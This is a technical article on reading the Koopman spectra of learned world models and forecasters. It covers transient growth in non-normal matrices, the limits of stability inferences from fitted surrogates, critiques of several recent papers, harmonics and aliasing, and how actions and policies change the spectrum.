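For a finite horizon, the relevant quantity is the matrix norm ‖Kᵗ‖, the largest factor by which t steps can stretch any vector. For a normal matrix, it equals the spectral radius to the power t. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) points out that for a non-normal matrix with a spectral radius below one, the norm can peak arbitrarily high. Some built-in models avoid this by using normal matrices, such as the diagonal matrix of Mondal and colleagues and the rotation-and-scaling blocks in Koopman Dreamer. Fitting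 a surrogate by least squares doesn't guarantee a normal matrix.

The norm, unlike the eigenvalues, depends on units. If we measure the second coordinate of A in units a hundred times smaller, the entry 10 becomes 0.1 and the transient growth disappears. It therefore makes sense to divide each dictionary function by its standard deviation over the recorded states before computing the norm, so that a vector of length one represents a typical deviation. Even then, the norm is a worst case over all vectors, including some that may not correspond to any state the network can reach.

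Non-normal matrices are also sensitive to small errors in their entries. Replacing the zero in the lower left corner of A with 0.001 changes the eigenvalues from 0.9 and 0.9 to 0.8 and 1.0, and any larger entry makes the matrix unstable. A normal matrix with spectral radius 0.9 would need a change of size 0.1 to reach 1.0. The ε-pseudospectrum describes this sensitivity as the set of all numbers that become eigenvalues under some change to the matrix of norm less than ε. *The non-modal onset of the tearing instability* (2018), a plasma physics paper, explains that this set stays within about ε of the eigenvalues for a normal matrix but can extend much further for a non-normal one.

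*Scalable Pseudospectral Analysis via Low-Rank Approximations of Dynamical Systems* (2026) connects strong non-normality with large transients, a short distance to instability, and a large cumulative effect. The cumulative effect matters for world models because every step of a rollout adds a new error. If each error has size 1 and the matrix is normal with spectral radius 0.9, the accumulated error cannot exceed 10. With A, errors of the same size in the second coordinate can build up to 1,000 in the first.

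A single number, the Kreiss constant, summarises how far the pseudospectra reach beyond the unit circle. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) gives the definition and the bounds for a d-by-d matrix:

```
𝒦(A) = sup over |z| > 1 of (|z| − 1) · ‖(zI − A)⁻¹‖

𝒦(A)  ≤  largest ‖Aᵗ‖ over all t  ≤  e · d · 𝒦(A)
```

In the example, 𝒦(A) is about 25, so the peak must lie between 25 and 136. The true peak is 38.7. According to *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix* (2019), a normal matrix with spectral radius at most one has a Kreiss constant of 1. The upper bound loosens as the dimension increases, and with 512 dimensions it is almost 1,400 times the lower bound. For a rollout of known length, computing ‖Kᵗ‖ at every step is therefore more informative.

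### From a stable matrix to a stable network

In a built-in Koopman model that encodes once and then only multiplies by K, the eigenvalues determine whether the latent state grows. The predictions also depend on the decoder. If the latent state goes to zero and the decoder is continuous, the prediction approaches the decoder's output at zero. A steep decoder can turn a small latent change into a large visible one, and a decoder whose output saturates can keep latent growth from showing in the predictions.

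With a fitted surrogate, the inference is much weaker. Let the map x → 0.5x + x² stand in for the network. Fitting the dictionary (x, x²) to states within 0.01 of zero gives, to two decimals,

```
next x    =  0.5 x  +  1.00 x²
next x²   =  0.0 x  +  0.25 x²
```

The first line is exact for every x. The second line omits terms in x³ and x⁴, which are negligible near zero. The eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.25, so repeated multiplication by K takes every starting point to zero. From x = 0.6, the forecasts are 0.66, 0.42 and 0.23, but the map itself gives 0.66, 0.77, 0.97 and 1.42, and then grows without bound. Under the map, only starting points between −1 and 0.5 converge to zero, and the recorded states contained no sign of this restriction. A network can even be chaotic while its fitted matrix has a spectral radius below one.

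The forecast also becomes inconsistent. After one step its two entries are 0.66 and 0.09, but the second should be the square of the first, 0.44. *An overview of Koopman-based control* (Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem and a common remedy, which is to project the forecast back to the original state and lift it again. The network of Bolager and colleagues does this at every step. In this example, projecting and lifting again restores the true map, including its divergence, which the eigenvalues of K do not show.

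Mauroy and Mezić (2014), in *Global stability analysis using the eigenfunctions of the Koopman operator*, prove conditions under which the inference is valid. They work in continuous time, but the idea is the same for discrete steps. If φ is a true, continuous eigenfunction with |λ| < 1, its value shrinks towards zero along every trajectory, so the state must approach the set where φ is zero. The proof requires a closed and bounded region that no trajectory leaves. The example has a true eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.5, but it grows without limit as x approaches 0.5, so it can't be used to prove anything about trajectories that start beyond that point.

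One eigenfunction is usually not enough to prove stability, because it may be zero on a large set. Suppose x₁ halves at every step and x₂ doubles. The dictionary (x₁, x₁²) is exactly closed and has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.25. Neither function depends on x₂, so these eigenvalues do not show that the state diverges. To prove that a fixed point in N dimensions attracts the whole region, Mauroy and Mezić therefore require N continuously differentiable eigenfunctions whose gradients at that point are linearly independent. The function x₁² would not count, because its gradient is zero at the fixed point.

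Eigenfunctions fitted to a neural network are only approximate. *Error bounds on analytic Koopman-based Lyapunov functions* (2026) shows that, under an invertibility condition, approximate eigenfunctions give a true Lyapunov function (a quantity that decreases along every trajectory) for a nearby surrogate system. Proving that the original system is stable also requires a bound on the difference between the two systems. Suppose the Lyapunov function V shrinks by 10 percent per step in the surrogate. If the error adds at most 5 percent of V per step, then V still shrinks by at least 5 percent per step in the original system, which is therefore stable. If the error instead adds at most a fixed amount ε per step, we can conclude only that V eventually falls to about 10ε, and the state could keep moving within that range forever.

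This approach works in control theory when the bound exists. *Kernel-based error bounds of bilinear Koopman surrogate models for nonlinear data-driven control* (2025) proves one for a kernel surrogate, and a controller that stabilises the surrogate for every error within the bound also stabilises the original system. For ordinary dictionaries, Strässer and colleagues report that existing bounds limit only the average squared error, if they cover the whole error at all. That average can be small even if the error is large in a rarely visited region, where a rollout might escape. Kernel methods can bound the error at every point, but the bound depends on how far apart the samples are. A grid with ten points along each axis of a 512-dimensional latent space would need 10⁵¹² samples. If the states occupy a much smaller surface within that space, fewer samples are enough, but the analyst has to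 show that rollouts stay on the surface.

### Eigenvalues of exactly one

The constant function has eigenvalue one in every system. If the dictionary includes it, ordinary least squares therefore gives K a spectral radius of at least one, even for a map that halves x at every step. The analyst has to set this eigenvalue aside before testing the others for stability.

The constant function's eigenvalue of one allows the forecast to settle at a nonzero value. For example, the map x → 0.5x + 1 settles at 2 from any start, and with the dictionary (1, x) its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. If both were below one, every forecast would end at zero. A ridge penalty that also covers the constant pulls the eigenvalue of one slightly inwards, so the forecast drifts away from 2 and eventually decays to zero.

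Mauroy and Mezić prove a more general version. For a stable system, eigenfunctions with |λ| = 1 describe motion on the attractor (the set where trajectories end up) and contain no information about whether trajectories reach it. A stable cycle, for example, has eigenvalues on the unit circle because the oscillation never dies out.

### KoopMotion

In *KoopMotion*, Li, Silva and colleagues (2025) learn motion plans for robots from demonstrations. For each of 30 handwriting patterns, they trained a model on seven pen strokes, using every 40th point. The dictionary contains the two position coordinates and 1,024 cosine functions with learned frequencies. The robot gets its velocity by lifting its current position, applying K once, and comparing the predicted next position with the current one. They state that the system is asymptotically stable, meaning that nearby states stay near the goal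 and eventually reach it, if and only if every eigenvalue of K has an absolute value below one. They conclude that the learned systems are stable because their plotted eigenvalues meet this condition.

The rule is correct for the linear recursion in the lifted space, but the robot instead lifts its position again at every step, as in the remedy that Strässer and colleagues describe. A dictionary of cosines is not guaranteed to be closed. Li, Silva and colleagues report that following the velocity field and propagating with K gave the same results. This suggests that the distinction made little difference on the paths they compared, but their finding is empirical and does not follow from the eigenvalues.

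The training objective also conflicts with the stability test. One loss term trains K to leave the lifted goal position unchanged. If training met this condition exactly, K would have an eigenvalue of one and would fail the test. If all eigenvalues are below one, repeated multiplication by K drives all 1,026 lifted coordinates to zero, but in general no position makes every cosine zero. K can pass the test only because training meets the goal condition approximately. For example, a mode with eigenvalue 0.999 shrinks by only 2.5 percent over the 25 steps of a training stroke, so the goal would look like a resting point even though the lifted state was slowly leaving it.

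Most of the spectrum is also uninformative. Li, Silva and colleagues restrict K to rank 32 to save parameters, so at least 994 of its 1,026 eigenvalues must be zero regardless of training.

Their simulations are better evidence than the spectrum and support convergence in the tested area well. They simulated paths from 500 random starting points for each pattern, 15,000 in all, and every path reached the goal or hit the edge of the test area. For paths that hit the edge, they extended the area to check that the paths would eventually converge. When the model was trained with the goal loss but without a second new loss term, the simulations showed a spurious attractor away from the goal. A spectrum that passed the test could not have revealed a second attractor in the velocity field, because a linear recursion with all eigenvalues below one has only one resting point. Li, Silva and colleagues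 acknowledge in their limitations that they have no guarantees for these properties.

### A continuous-time Koopman autoencoder

*Invertible continuous latent dynamic for long-term data assimilation in complex physical systems* (Grozavescu, Meunier and colleagues, 2026) presents a Koopman model of fluid flow. An encoder turns two successive frames into a latent vector, which follows dz/dt = Kz, and a decoder reconstructs the flow. K depends on physical parameters such as the Mach number but stays fixed during a rollout. The model does not re-encode its own predictions, so here the eigenvalues do determine whether the latent state grows.

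Grozavescu and colleagues correctly state that stability requires every eigenvalue to have a negative real part. They report that most do, and elsewhere describe the operator as globally stable. But a single eigenvalue with a positive real part makes the latent state grow from almost every starting point, so a majority is not enough for global stability.

The main evidence for stability is a 1,000-step rollout that stayed bounded, though it lost fine detail. At 0.1 seconds per step, this covers 100 seconds. A growth rate of 0.1 per second would multiply a mode by about 22,000 in that time and would probably be obvious. A rate of 0.01 per second would multiply it by only 2.7, so the rollout could still look stable, but after 10,000 steps the mode would also have grown by a factor of about 22,000. The experiment therefore supports stability over the tested horizon and makes fast growth unlikely,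 but it does not rule out slow growth.

Making every real part strictly negative would also be a problem, because all the modes would decay and the model would eventually predict a still picture. The test flows shed vortices behind a cylinder in a repeating pattern, with a period of about 30 steps in the longest test. To keep 90 percent of the oscillation's amplitude after 1,000 steps, the corresponding |λ| must be at least 0.9999. A good spectrum for this flow therefore has a pair of eigenvalues on or extremely close to the stability boundary and none beyond it. Counting the eigenvalues on the stable side is not enough to check for such a pair.

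Stability in this model comes from training, since the design does not enforce it. On a chaotic test equation, a model trained to predict one step ahead had a mean squared error of 89.9 over a 100-step evaluation. Training on two-step rollouts reduced this to 0.30, and ten-step rollouts to 0.10. Grozavescu and colleagues also penalise abrupt changes in the length of the latent vector. They say that without this penalty, rollouts 30 times longer than those in training diverge catastrophically. Their own ablation shows a milder effect, with the error on the 240-step flow test (30 times the training length) rising from 0.0149 to 0.0183 when the penalty is removed.

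Even a stable K can produce a growing rollout when it is advanced with Euler's method, which replaces exp(μΔt) with 1 + μΔt. The approximation can lie outside the unit circle when the exact value lies inside it. In the longest flow test, Euler's error was 19 with steps of 0.1 seconds, 221 with 0.15 seconds, and above 10¹⁴ with 0.5 seconds. The error of a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which approximates the exponential more closely, stayed near 15 at all three step sizes. Grozavescu and colleagues attribute the divergence to strongly damped modes, for which 1 + μΔt can fall below −1. The vortex oscillation may also contribute. It has a period of 3 seconds and no damping, so its amplitude should stay constant, but Euler's method with steps of 0.15 seconds makes it grow by 4.8 percent per step.

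## What do oscillating and slowly fading modes reveal?

While the absolute value of an eigenvalue determines stability, its angle in the complex plane determines whether the mode oscillates, and at what speed. If a Koopman matrix has real entries, its complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, ρ·exp(iθ) and ρ·exp(−iθ), and each pair acts on a plane in the lifted space. In suitable coordinates for that plane, one step multiplies the state by

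```
      | cos θ   −sin θ |
ρ  ·  |                |
      | sin θ    cos θ |
```

This is the same rotation by θ and scaling by ρ as in Koopman Dreamer's blocks, and a full turn takes 2π/θ steps. For the pair 0.98·exp(±0.2i), the period is 31.4 steps and the half-life is 34 steps, so each swing is 53 percent as large as the one before. In one of DreamerV3's 16-step rollouts, this mode completes only half a turn, so it would look like a drift from one extreme to the other rather than an oscillation.

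A mode with a positive real eigenvalue does not oscillate, while one with a negative real eigenvalue changes sign at every step. Its period is therefore two steps, the shortest that a one-step matrix can represent.

### Eigenvalues near the unit circle

The constant function and conserved quantities have an eigenvalue of exactly one, and so does a function that labels a region the system never leaves. For example, if a world model has learned two mazes with no passage between them, the function that equals 1 in the first maze and 0 in the second never changes as the system evolves.

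*Koopman Invariants as Drivers of Emergent Time-Series Clustering in Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Ruiz-Morales, Vanoost and colleagues, 2025) uses such labels to explain why JEPA models tend to group time series by type. If the data come from r separate regimes, none of which splits further, the eigenfunctions with eigenvalue one form an r-dimensional space. This space includes the constant function, because it is the sum of the labels. An encoder that outputs the labels makes prediction trivial, since the next label always equals the current one.

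Ruiz-Morales and colleagues tested this on 18 kinds of synthetic signal, with 10,000 sequences of each. The encoder turned a window of 768 time steps into 32 numbers, and a matrix M predicted the encoding of the window 256 steps later. M started as the identity matrix and ended within 2.34 percent of it. A 32-by-32 matrix that close to the identity must have all 32 eigenvalues within 0.14 of one, although the paper describes the spectrum as dominated by 18 eigenvalues near one. The spectrum therefore does not single out 18 regimes, and the starting value of M may be enough to explain why the eigenvalues are near one.

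When M was initialized randomly, training reached the same low loss with a dense matrix instead of the identity. Ruiz-Morales and colleagues attribute this to a change of basis. But the identity matrix is the same in every basis, so this explanation works only if M differs from the identity in directions that the encoder hardly uses. A change of basis leaves eigenvalues unchanged, so the eigenvalues of the randomly initialized M are the better test of the theory. The grouping has more direct support, because with a nonlinear predictor the clusters in the encodings had a purity of 65 percent, compared with 39 percent for an autoencoder with the same encoder architecture.

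A real eigenvalue just below one usually means slow memory, but the remembered quantity may either fade gradually or stay constant between rare jumps. Suppose an agent in one of two rooms, labelled +1 and −1, moves to the other with probability 0.001 at each step. The expected next label is 0.998 times the current one, so the label is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.998 and a half-life of 346 steps. In a single rollout, the label keeps its full value until the agent changes rooms, and only the average over many rollouts decays. A memory unit that loses 0.2 percent of its value per step has the same eigenvalue. Plotting the eigenfunction along individual rollouts shows whether it jumps or declines smoothly.

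Complex-conjugate pairs of eigenvalues on or near the unit circle indicate cycles, such as an animal's gait. *Data-driven geometric phase in biological locomotion* (Htet and Ishimoto, 2026) trains a Koopman autoencoder on recordings of zebrafish sperm, bull sperm and crawling nematodes. The encoder maps the body's shape, given as 13 to 29 angles along its centreline, to a point in a plane. The direction of that point from the origin is the phase of the gait. A disturbed body has the same phase as the regular motion it will eventually match.

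In all three species the points lay around a circle. The training loss penalises points away from the unit circle, and the matrix has the form of a rotation with scaling, so the circle is not evidence of a cycle. The reconstructions are better evidence, because on synthetic swimming data the two latent coordinates reproduced details of the waveform that a linear reduction to two dimensions lost.

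### Reading and ranking a mode

Each term in the mode decomposition has the form λᵗφ(x₀)v, and the eigenfunction value φ(x) shows when that mode is active. Along a rollout, φ(x) might jump when a robot's foot touches the ground, or stay near zero until the agent picks up a key. For a complex-conjugate pair of eigenvalues, the absolute value of φ(x) is the mode's current amplitude and its angle is the current phase.

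In the eigenmode v, the absolute value of each entry measures how strongly that quantity takes part in the activity, and the angle measures how far it runs ahead of or behind the others. If the entries for two legs are 1 and −1, the legs swing half a cycle apart. Decoding a complex mode gives a short loop of frames instead of a single image. To make the loop, the analyst adds a small multiple of the real part of exp(iα)v to a typical latent state, decodes the result, and repeats this for values of α around a full turn. With a nonlinear decoder, the loop can vary with where it starts, so several starting states are worth trying.

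If the matrix is part of the model, the analyst can also change an eigenvalue and watch the effect. *Learning Object-Centric Dynamic Modes from Video and Emerging Properties* (Comas Massague, Fernandez-Lopez and colleagues, 2023) does this with a video-prediction model that tracks each object, lifts its recent positions and sizes, advances them with a learned matrix, and draws the predicted frame. In one experiment, two digits moved in three dimensions, with their size on screen indicating depth. Raising the absolute value of one pair of eigenvalues above one made the digits' size oscillate strongly by the end of the sequence. Reducing the pair's angle by 20 degrees, almost to zero, nearly flattened the trajectory, and increasing the angle made the digits oscillate faster. These edits show what the pair does in the model, whereas the same edit to a fitted surrogate would change only the surrogate's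 forecast.

In a simpler experiment, the digits moved in circles. The learned matrix had a complex pair of eigenvalues on the unit circle, as expected, plus real eigenvalues. At least one real eigenvalue should be close to one, because the centre of each circle stays fixed. Comas Massague and colleagues obtained a very similar spectrum when they trained the model on the same motion with the top 29 of the 64 image rows masked. The complex pair is harder to interpret if the angular speed, which they drew at random, varied between sequences, because a single fixed pair can match only one speed exactly.

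They also tested how many modes the predictions need by discarding the eigenvalues with the smallest absolute values, while keeping every one above 0.5. With three pairs left, the prediction error for circular motion hardly changed, from 84.2 to 84.6. With four pairs left, the error for three-dimensional motion rose from 45.6 to 49.5. Modes whose eigenvalues have an absolute value below 0.5 shrink by at least 99.9 percent over the ten predicted frames, so the increase probably comes from the first few frames, when some of these modes are still large.

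Ranking by absolute value alone ignores this initial size. The contribution of mode j at step t is

```
|λⱼ|ᵗ · |φⱼ(x₀)| · ‖vⱼ‖
```

Suppose one mode has |λ| = 0.999 and a starting size of 0.01, and another has |λ| = 0.9 and a starting size of 1. The second mode is larger for the first 44 steps, so the first contributes little to a 16-step rollout. A sensible ranking averages each mode's squared contribution over typical starting states and over the horizon of interest. If the matrix is non-normal, large modes that almost cancel have to be interpreted together.

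Multiplying φ by any non-zero number c and dividing v by c leaves the forecast unchanged, so only the size of their product is meaningful. If c is complex, the scaling also shifts the phase of φ. *Generic Properties of Koopman Eigenfunctions for Stable Fixed Points and Periodic Orbits* (2020) notes that the phase eigenfunction of a stable cycle is unique only up to such a factor. Two fits to the same gait can therefore place phase zero at different points in the stride, and only phase differences within one fit are comparable.

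Repeated eigenvalues leave even more freedom in the choice of eigenfunctions. If two independent memory entries both have eigenvalue 0.99, their sum and difference are also eigenfunctions, and an algorithm may return any mixture of the two. The labels of the two mazes mix in the same way. The space that the eigenfunctions span and their combined contribution to the forecast are well defined, but the individual patterns are not. Nearly equal eigenvalues cause almost the same problem, because a small change in the data can rotate the eigenvectors within their shared space.

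### Why one cycle has many eigenvalues

The rule that products of eigenfunctions are eigenfunctions takes one line to prove:

```
φ₁(F(x)) · φ₂(F(x))  =  λ₁φ₁(x) · λ₂φ₂(x)  =  λ₁λ₂ · φ₁(x)φ₂(x)
```

For an undamped cycle with phase Θ, the basic eigenfunction is exp(iΘ), with eigenvalue exp(iθ). Its nth power, exp(inΘ), is also an eigenfunction, with eigenvalue exp(inθ). A single cycle of 31.4 steps therefore also has harmonics, which are eigenvalues with periods of 15.7 steps, 10.5 steps and so on. These harmonics let the model represent a repeating pattern of any shape.

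Htet and Ishimoto used this to describe how their organisms move through space. They expanded the motion as a sum of harmonics of the gait's phase, choosing the number of terms with a statistical criterion. Zebrafish sperm needed two terms, bull sperm three and nematodes four, although each organism has only one gait.

Symmetry can separate the harmonics. In *SKooP*, D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a Koopman model for a four-legged robot walking on its hind legs, with left–right mirror symmetry built into the networks. The symmetry splits the Koopman matrix into one block for quantities that stay the same under mirroring and another for quantities that change sign. In a regular walk, the mirror image of a posture is the posture half a stride later, so mirroring changes the sign of exp(iΘ) but not of its square. The first therefore belongs in the sign-changing block and the square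 in the other. Sideways sway repeats once per stride and body height twice, but it would be wrong to treat them as separate oscillators because both follow the same stride cycle.

The eigenvalues of decaying modes also multiply, which is why the two-variable map has the eigenvalue 0.81 = 0.9². In *On the algebra of Koopman eigenfunctions and on some of their infinities*, Monfared, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) take the continuous-time counterpart of that map and add x₁x₂ and x₁³ to the dictionary. In the discrete map, these two functions add the eigenvalues 0.45 and 0.729, so all five eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.5 or products of these. Monfared and colleagues call the eigenfunctions that generate the others principal, and multiply them to compute further eigenfunctions instead of enlarging the dictionary.

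Kvalheim and Revzen (2019) show in *Existence and uniqueness of global Koopman eigenfunctions for stable fixed points* that, under certain conditions, every smooth eigenfunction of a stable cycle is a finite sum of products of the phase function and decaying principal eigenfunctions. The number of decaying principal eigenfunctions is one less than the dimension of the state. For example, a two-dimensional system with a cycle that advances by θ = 0.2 radians per step, and whose disturbances shrink by a factor of 0.8 per step, has the eigenvalues 0.8ᵐ·exp(0.2in) for every integer n and every integer m ≥ 0. A fit that found 21 of these eigenvalues would still describe only one cycle and one rate of recovery.

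Products of eigenfunctions can create slow modes without a slow process. If two independent cycles advance by 0.20 and 0.23 radians per step, multiplying the faster cycle's phase function by the conjugate of the slower one's gives an eigenfunction that advances at the beat frequency of 0.03 radians per step, with a period of about 209 steps.

Fractional powers have a similar effect. *Applied Koopmanism* (2012) shows that if an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ is never zero, raising it to a real power r gives another eigenfunction, with eigenvalue λʳ. In the two-variable map, |x₁| has eigenvalue 0.9 away from x₁ = 0. Raising |x₁| to the power 0.01 gives a function with eigenvalue 0.999 and a half-life of 658 steps, although x₁ itself halves every 6.6 steps. The small power makes the function so flat that a large drop in x₁ barely changes its value. Smooth dictionaries exclude this function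 because it has a sharp point at zero, but a flexible learned dictionary could approximate it.

The number of distinct eigenvalues can be higher than the number of mechanisms, because one oscillator can also produce harmonics, or lower, because two identical, independent oscillators share the same eigenvalue. To test whether one mode is the second harmonic of another, the analyst can check whether its eigenfunction φ₂ is proportional to φ₁², the square of the other mode's eigenfunction, over held-out states. If it is, the second mode does not represent a separate process. A 2:1 frequency ratio is weaker evidence, since two unrelated oscillators can have that ratio by chance.

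The product rule generally fails for models that draw their next state at random, because the average of a product is not the product of the averages. In a Dreamer-style model, this failure can help distinguish damped motion from phase noise. If an oscillation with |λ| = 0.98 fades because the motion is damped, its second and third harmonics have absolute values of 0.96 and 0.94. If each rollout instead keeps oscillating at full strength but its phase receives independent, normally distributed errors at each step, the nth harmonic has absolute value 0.98 to the power n², which gives 0.92 and 0.83. Higher harmonics fade much faster in this second case because a phase error shifts them by a larger part of their own cycle.

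### Aliasing: when a cycle looks constant

An eigenvalue gives the rotation per step only up to full turns. *Koopman Generative Operators for Efficient Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting*, by Marshanski, Nochumsohn and colleagues (2026), provides an example. Their model is a forecaster, not a world model, but it has a built-in Koopman matrix. It divides a time series into patches of 24 measurements, and each multiplication by the matrix advances the latent state by one patch. A cycle of T measurements should therefore have an angle of 360° × 24/T.

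Marshanski and colleagues trained the model on nine datasets with four forecast horizons each and looked at the 2 percent of eigenvalues with the largest absolute values. The ETTm and ETTh datasets contain measurements from electricity transformers, taken at different sampling intervals.

| Data | Time between measurements | Cycle | Expected angle | Angle found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm | 15 minutes | one day | 90° | 90.1° |
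| Weather | 10 minutes | one day | 60° | 59.9° |
| Electricity | one hour | one week | 51.4° | 51.5° |
| Traffic | one hour | one week | 51.4° | 51.6° |
| ETTh | one hour | one day | 360°, same as 0° | 0° |

Harmonics also appeared, for example at 120.3° for Weather and 102.9° for Electricity. Exchange rates, which have no calendar cycle, showed no consistent angle. The design does not set these angles, so the close agreement is good evidence that the matrix has learned the cycles, although the analysis covers only one random seed.

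In the hourly ETTh data, a patch lasts exactly one day, so the daily cycle makes a full turn between patches and its eigenvalue falls on the positive real axis. All of the largest ETTh eigenvalues lie there. The eigenvalues alone therefore can't distinguish a strong daily rhythm from a slowly fading average. In the hourly Electricity and Traffic data, the daily cycle's eigenvalue must also fall on the real axis, which leaves only the weekly cycle with a nonzero angle.

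Even a matching angle is ambiguous. In the ETTm data, an eight-hour cycle turns by 270° per patch, which is the same as −90°. The pair at ±90° could therefore come from a daily cycle, an eight-hour cycle or a mixture. Retraining with a different patch length would distinguish the two cycles, because their angles would change by different amounts. The decoded mode can also help, because it covers all 24 measurements within a patch and can show whether they rise and fall once or several times.

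In this study, the eigenvalues' absolute values need to be interpreted differently from their angles, because Marshanski and colleagues divide the matrix by its norm whenever the norm exceeds one. This keeps every eigenvalue's absolute value at or below one, whatever the data. The spectral radius ranges from 0.59 to 0.96 across the 36 combinations of dataset and horizon, but the absence of values above one is a result of the constraint, not a finding about electricity or traffic.

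How far the radii fall below that limit is also a poor guide to how long the cycles last. For one of the ETTm datasets, the average radius is 0.79 per patch. With four patches a day, even the most persistent mode would lose 61 percent of its size daily, which is implausible for a rhythm that returns every day. The model can still forecast the rhythm because it rescales each predicted latent state to a standard size before decoding it. Shrinking all modes by the same factor therefore barely changes the forecast, and only their decay relative to one another matters.

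In their main control experiments with Koopman Dreamer, Li and colleagues restricted the eigenvalue radii of A to an interval that gives every mode a half-life between 4.3 and 13.5 steps. The absence of slower modes in A therefore doesn't show whether the environment contains slow processes.

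## How do actions and policies change what the spectrum describes?

In a world model, the next latent state x′ = F(x, u) depends on the action u, so one state can have many successors. The Koopman operator requires a single rule for what happens next, so the model has no spectrum until the analyst specifies how actions are chosen.

*Generalizing Koopman Theory to allow for inputs and control* (2016) handles actions by using observables that depend on both the state and the action. One step turns f(x, u) into f(F(x, u), u′), where F(x, u) is the next state and u′ is the next action. The dynamics do not determine u′, so the analyst can set it to zero, keep it equal to u or compute it from a policy, and each choice gives a different operator. *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Control (SINDYc)* (2016) describes the result as a parameterised family of operators. If there are only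 a few discrete actions, the analyst can also hold one action fixed at a time. Brunton and colleagues explain that each action then has its own ordinary Koopman operator and spectrum.

### The linear control form

The simplest model with actions adds one term to the Koopman matrix:

```
z′ = A z + B u
```

Here z is the lifted state, and each column of B is the change that one unit of one action adds to z. Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2014), in *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*, fit both matrices with a single regression (DMD with control, or DMDc). With the recorded states X and their successors Y arranged as in plain DMD, and the actions as the columns of U, they stack U underneath X and compute

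```
[A  B] = Y · [X ; U]⁺
```

The same formula works for lifted states. If B is already known, they subtract BU from Y and fit A alone.

The meaning of A's eigenvalues depends on how the actions are generated. For example, a model with one state variable might follow x′ = 1.1x + u under the policy u = −0.3x.

| Actions | Factor per step | What shrinks or grows |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 1.1 | The state of the model left alone |
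| Chosen by the policy | 0.8 | The state of the model and policy together |
| Replayed from a recording | 1.1 | The gap between two rollouts with the same actions |

If two rollouts start from different states and receive the same actions, subtracting one from the other cancels the Bu terms, so the gap d between them obeys d′ = Ad. A small error in the starting state would therefore grow 73-fold over 45 steps of replayed actions. When the policy instead reacts to each predicted state, as in the rollouts that train Dreamer's policy, the same error shrinks by 20 percent per step.

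The factor of 0.8 also gives no reason to look for a limit on which states a policy can control, whereas the eigenvalue of 1.1 does. If actions can't exceed 1 in absolute value, the strongest correction at x = 10 gives 1.1 × 10 − 1 = 10, so from any state above 10, x keeps growing whatever the policy does.

### Actions whose effect depends on the state

In the linear form an action has the same effect everywhere. This is wrong for many environments, since a step to the left moves an agent across an open floor but not through a wall. Lifting can also create the problem where the original action was simple. Add an action to the first variable of the two-variable map, so that x₁ → 0.9x₁ + u. The square then becomes

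```
x₁² → 0.81 x₁² + 1.8 x₁u + u²
```

The dictionary (x₁, x₂, x₁²) was closed without actions, but now the effect of u on x₁² depends on x₁. If the action were added to x₂ instead, the linear form would still be exact, because the dictionary contains no square of x₂.

A bilinear model includes products of actions and lifted states:

```
z′ = A z + B u + Σⱼ uⱼ Nⱼ z
```

For a constant action u, the matrix that multiplies z is A + Σⱼ uⱼNⱼ, so its eigenvalues depend on u. For x′ = (0.9 + 0.2u)x, each step multiplies the state by 0.9 under u = 0, so it decays, and by 1.1 under u = 1, so it grows.

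Even the full list of spectra, one for each action, doesn't settle stability when the actions change over time. Suppose that one action multiplies the state by M₁ and another by M₂:

```
       | 0   2 |            | 0   0 |              | 4   0 |
M₁  =  |       |     M₂  =  |       |     M₁M₂  =  |       |
       | 0   0 |            | 2   0 |              | 0   0 |
```

All eigenvalues of M₁ and M₂ are zero, and repeating either action sends every state to zero within two steps. But an agent that alternates between them, starting from (1, 0), quadruples the state every two steps.

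*LEON* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives the bilinear form for mechanical systems, where forces enter the equations of motion linearly. In continuous time, the chain rule implies that the rate of change of every observable is also linear in the forces. For example, if dx₁/dt = μx₁ + u, the rate of change of x₁² is 2μx₁² + 2x₁u, with no u² term. Restricting the model to finitely many observables leaves a residual, and a discrete time step adds an error that shrinks with the square of the step length.

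Lu and colleagues build a network from this derivation, but it is harder to interpret than the derivation suggests. It advances visual features with a diagonal matrix plus a weighted sum of other matrices, but a nonlinear network computes the weights from the current features and a summary of the intended action. A second network adds a correction. The diagonal entries are therefore not the full model's eigenvalues when the action is zero, and the same is true of the eigenvalues of A in Koopman Dreamer.

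### When the policy hides the dynamics

If the analyst of the earlier system x′ = 1.1x + u only has recordings made under the policy u = −0.3x, every recorded pair satisfies x′ = 0.8x, so a fit that ignores u gives an eigenvalue of 0.8. This value is correct for the model and policy together, but an analyst who took it for the model's own eigenvalue would conclude that an unstable system is stable.

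Adding the actions to the regression does not help with these recordings. Because u is an exact function of x, every pair of numbers a and b with a − 0.3b = 0.8 fits the data perfectly, including the true values (1.1, 1) but also (0.8, 0) and (0.5, −1). The pseudoinverse gives the solution with the smallest norm, a ≈ 0.73 and b ≈ −0.22. DMDc would thus return an eigenvalue of about 0.73, which matches neither the model alone (1.1) nor the model with its policy (0.8), and the wrong sign for the action's effect.

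Proctor and colleagues give a similar example. Their system has eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.1, and a controller sets u = −x₁, so the first variable halves at every step and the system appears stable. They recover 1.5 exactly from four pairs of states, but they supply the true B. If B were unknown, those four pairs would not be enough to separate A from B.

Varying the actions independently of the state solves this problem. If u = −0.3x + e, where e is random, the same state occurs with different actions, so the regression can separate the effects of u and x. However, e has to be large enough. If each step also adds fresh noise to x, and e is a tenth as large as that noise, an estimate of a from 1,000 steps has a standard error of about 0.10, which is too large to distinguish 1.1 from 1. If e is as large as the noise, the standard error is about 0.016. The regression must still include u, since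 leaving it out gives 0.8 however large e is.

This remedy is easy to apply in a world model because the analyst can restart it from the same latent state and try several actions. However, random actions may lead to latent states that the training data hardly covered, where the model's predictions are unreliable. Adding small random changes to the policy's own actions keeps the model closer to states covered in training but separates A from B less clearly.

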